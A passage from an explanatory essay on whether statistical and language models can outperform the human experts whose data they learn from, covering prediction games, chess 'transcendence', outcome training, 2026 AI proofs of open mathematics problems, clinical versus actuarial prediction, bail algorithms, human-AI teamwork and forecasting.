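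Accuracy counts only the top guess, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to compare log loss, which depends on the probability given to the true token. Because a person can't give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, players in a second game saw two candidates, the true token and one generated by a small network, and estimated how likely each was. Comparing the true token with every other token in this way would give its probability. If there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought "dog" was twice as likely as the true token "cat" and "cow" half as likely, the player's probability for "cat" would be 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. With a real vocabulary, Shlegeris and colleagues had to estimate the denominator from a few sampled tokens. The 54 players in this game did worse than the small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

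The second result is weaker than the first because it rests on only 120 passages and some players found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at stating odds would also do badly in this game, even if they knew the language well. Still, both games suggest that models predict text better than people, and the earlier evidence that people were better was poor. A 2020 presentation had put human perplexity at 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, but Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to an extrapolation from people's ratings of how human some sentences sounded.

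Beating people at these games does not show that a network reasons better than they do. The networks were small and are now old, and people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences in style that no reader would care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the networks may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

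### Does predicting text require a model of what produced it?

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, which is also an argument against the ceiling. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the entry "8,051, 83, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A reader who has seen only 8,051 must factor it to predict the rest, which is harder. For large primes, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

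Other text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, so predicting it can take more knowledge than the scientists had when they began. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. A pupil needs no skill to forget to carry a digit, but a teacher has to understand both addition and the pupil to predict which sums the pupil will get wrong.

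Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. He argued that a good enough network could then work out how a person with greater insight than anyone in its data would behave, and that a user could ask it to do so. Patel asked where the network would get the insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

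The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary people to an imaginary wise person. If a network has learned what makes some people reason better than others, it could perhaps extend that pattern and reason better than any of them. But it may have learned only how readers expect a wise person to sound, which would be enough to produce a convincing answer to Sutskever's request.

Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the networks' training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that being human has no fixed level of difficulty, and that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular network will reach. These objections don't refute the narrower claim that text prediction, like many other tasks, still rewards improvement after a network reaches human ability.

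But training may reward a particular improvement only weakly. Suppose one token in ten million completes a factorisation, and a network that could factor would save 10 bits on each. Its average loss would fall by only a millionth of a bit per token. Slightly better guesses about commas could easily lower the loss more, so training might never produce the ability to factor. A network can also reach a low loss without learning the model one might expect. The network trained on orbits, for example, predicted them almost perfectly without learning Newton's law.

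*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends the other side by comparing this training with predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns that resembles Hawkins's. If the theory is right, learning by prediction can produce a system that reasons. That wouldn't show that any given network can reason, which has to be tested on the task itself.

### A chess player better than its teachers

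Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on chess. In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), they define transcendence as a model outperforming every source of the data it learned to imitate. If R is the average reward on some task, f₁ to f_k are the sources and f is the model, the condition is

R(f) > the largest of R(f₁), …, R(f_k)

Beating the average source isn't enough. The model has to beat the best one.

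The researchers took human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the text of the games, one character at a time. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The researchers did not give the networks the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, they had them play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

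The results depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how closely a network's choices follow its probabilities. In the usual method, a program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it plays them with those frequencies at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, and the top move's share rises to 66 percent after rescaling. At 0.001, the network almost always plays the top move.

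At temperature 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although another figure in the paper shows the first nearer 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 or 1500 would score more than 90 percent against someone rated 1000. This advantage disappeared at temperature 1. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the players it was trained on at any temperature.

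Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time.

A network that imitates these experts perfectly gives each answer a probability equal to the share of experts who chose it. At temperature 1, this is like picking an expert at random for every question, so the network is right 70 percent of the time. At a very low temperature, it always gives the majority's answer and is right 78.4 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source at temperature 1 if every source is equally likely to have answered each question, because its expected reward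 is then the average of theirs.

The vote helps only if the mistakes differ. If the three experts always err together, the majority is right 70 percent of the time and the network gains nothing. If each expert is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2 percent. One source can be enough if its mistakes are random. If a player usually finds the best move and otherwise picks any legal move at random, the best move is still the most common choice in the data.

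In chess, the gain came largely from a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move made by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, to about 40 percent, and by more than 5 points in some positions. At the lower temperature, the network also chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent.

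The same explanation may account for the network that failed. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than players rated up to 1000, so there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve. This is plausible, but most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the comparison covers mainly openings and endings. A more direct test would train networks on groups of equally strong players, with more disagreement in some groups than in others.

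Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Their networks, at a rating of 1500, were also far below the best human players.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people it learned from. One is to take a vote among them, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalization, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

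Abreu and colleagues tested each in an invented world. They took the structure of a large database of facts and gave everything in it a fictional name, so no model could have been trained on the facts before. They then had simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, write paragraphs about this world, and trained language models on the paragraphs. In the test of generalization, the experts wrote only true facts.

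| Route | What the data must contain | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | many sources on the same questions, with independent errors | 100 experts who each know 20 percent of the facts | over 80 percent correct at temperature 0 |
| Selection | people who write more about what they know than about what they don't | experts who each know 1 or 10 percent of the facts, in different areas | nearly all correct, given enough experts |
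| Generalization | many varied examples of facts being combined | questions that need two facts from different experts | 34 percent correct, against 20 percent for a simple shortcut |

In the denoising result, voting helped even though most of the experts were wrong, because there were many possible wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 were spread across the wrong ones, so the right answer was still usually the most common. Voting did harm in the example of three experts because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so everyone who was wrong voted for it.

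Selection can help even when many people share a misconception, as real people often do. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 percent of the time and about cooking 30 percent, and a cook is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions on each subject, both score 60 percent. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 also scores 60 percent. But if the lawyer writes 90 percent of the text about law, the imitator is right about law 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent of the time. If the cook also writes 90 percent of the text about cooking, the imitator scores 84 percent on the whole test and beats both of them, still at temperature 1. In the experiments, accuracy also rose as the experts kept more closely to their own fields.

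Generalization was much harder. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another which river runs through that town, while nobody knows which river runs through the composer's birthplace. The model had learned nearly all the single facts and had trained on 80,000 example questions whose two facts came from the same expert. It still answered only about a third of the questions whose facts came from different experts. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised this to 37 percent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, the name of the town, raised it to over 60 percent, because the model then had to look up only one fact at a time. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem into one of selection.

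These experiments show what is possible when the data meet the conditions, but they don't measure how well real text meets them. In real text, people copy one another's errors, and confident amateurs write a great deal about law. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call "skill discovery", which presumably means finding something that isn't already in what the sources know.

### Rewarding correct answers instead of imitation

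Suppose 99 people in 100 use a method that gives the wrong answer to a certain kind of problem, and one uses a method that works. A network that imitates them perfectly gets the problem right one time in a hundred. Lowering its sampling temperature makes it worse, because it then uses the wrong method even more often.

Training on outcomes can reverse this. The model attempts the problem 1,000 times and a program checks the answers. About ten are right, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to them more likely. If developers repeat this cycle, the method that works can become the model's usual one, even though hardly anyone in the original data used it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, similar to how Ashby's chess player was meant to keep whatever won more games. The people in the data no longer limit how well the model can do, because its score doesn't depend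 on agreeing with them.

People can still limit how good a model becomes if they supply the reward. In his 2023 interview, Sutskever described the method then used for chatbots, in which people's feedback trains a reward function that then trains the model. A model trained this way learns to give answers that people approve of, and they may approve of a mistake they can't detect. A program that tests code or checks a proof doesn't have this weakness, though it can check only what its test covers. Developers can also train forecasting models on outcomes, but each outcome may take months to arrive.

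Outcome training also needs some successes to begin with. If the model finds a working method once in a billion attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly teach it nothing. As with Ashby's chess games, each attempt, however long, provides at most one bit, while imitation gives the network something to learn from at every token. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* describes reinforcement learning as much less efficient than training on text, and argues that scaling it up another 10 or 100 times would be prohibitively expensive.

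In that later interview with Patel, Sutskever also said he thought developers tend to choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. If models generalise poorly too, this could explain why they scored so well on tests and then disappointed people in practice. A high score after outcome training is therefore better evidence of how well a model does the tasks it was trained on than of how well it reasons in general.

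### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because there is no human solution to copy. If a person or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, software can also check that every step follows from earlier ones. Someone must still confirm that the statement in the code is the problem mathematicians had in mind, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a trivial statement labeled with the name of a famous problem.

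On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results from the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, a success rate of about 9 percent. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372, and 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in this kind of mathematics.

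OpenAI's October results included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who said the result had simplified his work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof was still unchecked in late November.

The most prominent claims concern the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* relays a report that the work used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, and describes the result as solving part of the problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that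 the solution's Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It convened five outside physicists, who checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They accepted the result without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't published. The other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed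 in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

The best-checked of these results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other tools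 confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. By early December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Three days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined expressions can't be computed efficiently by arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written checkers, but found no documented review by independent mathematicians.

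Neither voting among human sources nor selecting the best expert's answer can explain a correct proof of a previously unsolved problem, because the data contained no right answer. Generalization is a more plausible explanation. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built, and Balaban's techniques played a similar part in the Yang–Mills proof. Yet most of what human mathematicians do also builds on known parts, and they had access to the same published work but hadn't found the proofs.

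It is less clear what made the models capable of this. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it trained its model, so the results can't be confidently attributed to outcome training. Search may also have contributed. If each attempt at a proof had one chance in 1,000 of being right, 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one correct proof, and a checker could pick it out. In Ashby's terms, the checker would do part of the selection.

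The Riemann proof also involved a person. By Alpöge's account, he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof shows that a system which began by predicting human text can contribute steps that its expert partner couldn't, in a subject where software can check whether they are right. It doesn't show what Claude would have done alone, because it was the work of a mathematician using a machine.

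## Where have statistical predictors beaten expert judgement?

Most of the judgements people pay experts for can't be checked line by line, the way software can check a proof. A parole board, for example, learns whether it was right about a prisoner only when he reoffends or stays out of trouble. Researchers began comparing experts with formulas on questions like this in the 1920s, using formulas simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand.

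### Clinicians against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining information. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, an equation or a table turns the facts into a forecast, so everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Both methods can use the same kinds of information. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into an equation as easily as the patient's age.

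Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's account of a typical study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted each student's first-term grades from their high school rank and aptitude test score, using an equation from an earlier group of students. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, made their own predictions with the same information plus several more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview.

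Sarbin measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no linear relation between predictions and results and 1 means a perfect positive one. For women, the counsellors reached 0.69 and the equation 0.70; for men, they reached 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted the men's result as a significant win for the equation. Either way, the interview and extra tests gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

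An older study, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, covered 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, were in each man's favour or against him. Predictions of success based on this count were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, so the cases they judged were probably easier.

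Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he judged relevance. In all but one, the formula roughly matched or beat the clinicians, and Grove and Meehl report that the exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl interpreted these results cautiously, since nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis. He also knew little about the clinicians' skill, and some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because their weights came from the same people whose results they then "predicted".

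Forty years of further research produced much the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8, with the other 64 too close to call. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least roughly as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

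In most of these studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more. Grove and Meehl therefore attribute the eight studies in which clinicians did better to chance and this extra information. They found no field where clinicians reliably did better. They would also decide ties in the formula's favour because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate, and the formula was clearly more accurate in slightly less than half the studies.

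### Why crude formulas do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the weights in these formulas hardly matter. He examined how well the admission files of graduate students at the University of Oregon had predicted the ratings their teachers later gave them. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers', though only 23 students had usable committee ratings. A formula that put each student's test score, college grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights reached 0.48.

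Dawes compared several ways of choosing weights. To build a "model of the judge", a researcher finds the weighted sum that best reproduces one person's predictions, then uses it in place of the person. For the random formulas, he and a colleague fixed the direction of each input, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, but chose the size of each weight at random. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome in four of the studies he summarised.

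| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights from past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

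A model built only from a person's predictions can predict better than that person does. The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. They judge the same file differently when they are tired, or when the previous file was very good. Suppose a judge's underlying rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and the judge adds random variation with as much variance as the rule itself. The correlation then falls to 0.50/√2, or about 0.35, which is close to what happened to the Illinois judges. A formula that applies the same rule consistently keeps the correlation of 0.50.

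But inconsistency can't be the full explanation, because random weights did about as well as the judges' own. Once a formula counts each input in the right direction, its exact weights make little difference. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Calculating the best weights from past cases can even make predictions worse when there are few cases, because the weights then reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that the calculation starts to help at about 15 or 20 cases per input.

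The formulas still depended on people to know that grades and test scores were worth looking at, and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. In a 1972 study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They coded what they saw and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their codings did predict survival, which suggests that the doctors had identified what mattered but combined it badly.

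Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, and the models of them about 72 percent. When another researcher put the financial ratios on a more suitable scale, the result reversed, and 72 percent of the models beat the officers they were based on. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80 percent of the firms correctly. This probably overstates the ratio's accuracy, since he already knew which firms had gone bankrupt, but it still suggests that the officers made poor use of the ratios they had asked for.

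### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who has just learned that the professor broke his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him at home. Nobody would have included broken legs in the formula, because they are too rare for past data to show their effect.

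Everyone agrees that broken-leg cases exist, but overruling a formula helps only if people can tell a broken leg from a fact that merely feels important. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert overrules it in ten. If the expert is no better than chance at spotting the formula's errors, the formula was right in about eight of those ten. Overruling it then makes eight right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, which leaves about 74 correct. The expert beats the formula only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule.

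In an early study, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students after interviewing each for about an hour. According to the passage Pollock quotes, eleven of them were less accurate than a formula with two inputs, and the other three weren't significantly better. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction beforehand, they still tended to be less accurate than the formula, although this result was only borderline significant. Consulting the formula did help the worst counsellors, who then predicted as well as the best ones.

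Most of the clinicians in the 136 studies had information that the formulas lacked, so decisive facts must have been rare, or the clinicians must have missed them. An average can still hide a few cases where such a fact made the expert right and the formula wrong. To find them, a researcher would have to look at the cases where the two disagree, but in many settings the expert's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

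### Bail and reoffending

When American judges set bail, they decide whether a defendant can go home until the trial, and in New York they are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York cases to predict who would fail to appear. They estimated that the city could have used the algorithm's ranking to cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or to jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

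These are simulations, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the data. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 fail to appear. The judge jails the other 20 because of something in their behaviour in court, and half of them would have failed to appear. A researcher who assumes that the 20 resemble the 80 expects only 2 of them to fail to appear, and so credits the algorithm with an improvement it would not achieve.

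Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the differences between judges. Chance largely decides which judge gets which case, and some judges release many more people than others. The team took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail also, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm's choices still produced fewer failures than the stricter judges' decisions, and the comparison didn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

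The researchers also built a model of the judges, much as Dawes had described, and it outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of a defendant's manner or their own mood that day, their predictions generally got worse. If they had been spotting "broken legs", unusual but relevant facts that the model missed, these departures would have made them more accurate. This does not prove that the algorithm makes better decisions overall, because a judge may also care about a defendant's job or family, and the calculation gives those no value.

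In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants from a Florida county would reoffend within two years. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving their age, sex and criminal history. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the majority vote of a group of 20 was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, scored 65 percent on the same defendants. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions scored within a couple of points of COMPAS.

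Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told people after every answer whether it was right, which is feedback that judges don't get. When Lin and colleagues withheld it, people fell further behind the algorithms. The algorithms also outperformed people when both received a fuller list of risk factors, and on all three of the other sets of defendants the team tried. The original tie, which many readers took to mean that the algorithm was worthless, seems to have depended on giving people a few well-chosen facts and constant feedback.

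Dawes's explanation fits better here than the expectation that fuller information would help people most, because a longer file gives people more information to combine, and they are bad at combining it.

### Research results and diagnoses

Language models have extended these comparisons to material that a clerk could not put into an equation. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested whether models could predict the results of neuroscience experiments. They took summaries of recent papers and wrote a second version of each, changing the result but not the background or method. For example, activity in a brain region might go down instead of up. The models and 171 neuroscientists had to pick the real version. The researchers counted the version with the lower log loss as a model's choice.

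The models averaged 81 percent accuracy and the neuroscientists 63 percent. Even the 20 percent of neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest on a given question reached only 66 percent. The team found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered result, which suggests they were also using the background and method.

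Choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result before anyone has run the experiment, because the right answer is already on the page. The models were also compared with individual neuroscientists working alone, and a panel that pooled its answers would probably have done better. Within those limits, the models clearly did better than the humans, which makes sense in a field where the relevant evidence is scattered over far more papers than anyone can read.

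If a model receives a written case that contains all the important findings, a doctor has already done the part of the work that people do well, a problem the Hodgkin's study hinted at. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tried to avoid this in 2025 with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model or doctor began with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each at a price, before naming the disease. A system that ran OpenAI's o3 model as a panel of imaginary doctors got 80 percent right, while experienced general physicians working on some of the same cases got 20 percent.

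A fourfold lead is very large, but the physicians weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, and a general practitioner would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The journal also chooses its cases because they are unusual. None of the patients were healthy, so the test can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in somebody with an ordinary headache. It does show that a language model can now do better than physicians, at least on written cases, both at combining information and at choosing which information to collect, a task still left to people in Dawes's time.

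### When people and machines work together

People who can consult a machine often do worse than the machine alone, even though they could copy its answers. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The pairs usually beat the people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

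The average combines two opposite results. Adding the machine tended to improve on people working alone when they were better than the machine, but when the machine was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine's advice. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying images, while creating text or other content showed signs of a gain. Most of the systems tested were much weaker than current ones, which may make the finding more worrying, since people now more often work with a machine that is better than they are.

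Doctors have shown the same pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, but the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. A study a year later, covering nearly 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, was more encouraging. Staff with a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than staff without it, as judged by independent doctors. The study did not test the model alone, so it shows only that staff did better with the model than without it.

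One way to combine human and machine predictions is to show a person the machine's answer and let them decide. Another is to use a formula to set how much weight the person's judgement gets. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), what matters is whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm one could realistically use, even if people are less accurate on average. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert's poor predictions may still contain information the algorithm lacks.

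Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turned this into a test for broken legs. They first sort the cases into groups within which no model of the chosen type can predict who will have the outcome. They then check whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcomes inside each group. If they are, the expert has found something those models can't, either because it isn't in the data or because it is too hard for them to learn.

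For example, suppose an algorithm reads a group of patients' X-rays and gives each patient a 50 percent chance of a collapsed lung, and half of them have one. The algorithm's squared error is 0.25. A doctor who has seen the patients says yes to half of them and no to the rest, and is right 70 percent of the time with either answer. If the hospital treats these answers as certain, the squared error is 0.30, so the doctor does worse than the algorithm. But if a formula turns each yes into a 70 percent chance and each no into 30 percent, the error drops to 0.21, lower than that of the algorithm or the doctor alone. Alur and colleagues prove that the gain in such a group is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, minus a small allowance for groups whose members aren't perfectly alike. Here the covariance is 0.1, so the minimum gain is 0.04,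 which equals the drop from 0.25 to 0.21.

In a test of the method on real chest X-rays, the doctors were no better than the algorithms on average. But human judgement improved the prediction in groups that made up nearly 30 percent of the patients, a much larger share than the broken-leg example suggests, and the method could identify these groups in advance. Human judgement added a lot even where several algorithms agreed, which is where a hospital might feel safest leaving the doctor out. The older studies may have missed gains like these because they compared only the overall accuracy of each method, or because the clinicians had to find the exceptions themselves.

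The same reasoning applies when the machine is the weaker partner. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, started with forecasts that already existed, mostly from prediction markets and groups of human forecasters, and asked whether four language models could improve them. They combined the forecasts with the formula

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's, and λ is how far to move from one towards the other. The best λ depends on whether the model tends to disagree in the direction in which the existing forecast is wrong. If the two disagree by a lot but the disagreement has nothing to do with the errors, the best λ is zero and the model is useless, however confident it sounds.

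On 4,974 questions, the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, much worse than the 0.076 of the existing forecasts after they were corrected for calibration. A version of the formula that used all four models and learned different weights for different sources lowered the score to 0.073, an improvement of 3.35 percent. The models contributed most where few people had taken part, with an average weight of 0.20 in the smallest markets and crowds, compared with about 0.03 in the busiest markets and largest crowds.

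The gain is small, and on a separate set of 1,173 later questions it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The models were also modest and had no access to news. But Tiwari and colleagues found that when they showed the models the existing forecast first, the value of combining the two forecasts fell by about half. This may also explain part of the trouble with human-machine pairs, because the counsellors who saw the formula's prediction and the physicians who had GPT-4 open beside them were in a similar position. If people behave as these models did, a hospital would do better to record the doctor's opinion before showing her the machine's prediction.

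## Can language models forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters?

The models that Tiwari and colleagues combined with human forecasts had no access to the news, but the systems that compete with the best human forecasters today do a lot of research before they answer. As far as anyone has been able to measure, these systems are now about as accurate as those forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

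Most of these comparisons set a high bar by using superforecasters or similar professionals, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen and which wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

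### How a forecasting system works

The simplest kind of system gives a language model a question, the exact rules for deciding the answer and a summary of recent news. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran 65 such bots with the same prompt in early 2026 to compare the models behind them. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each possible answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

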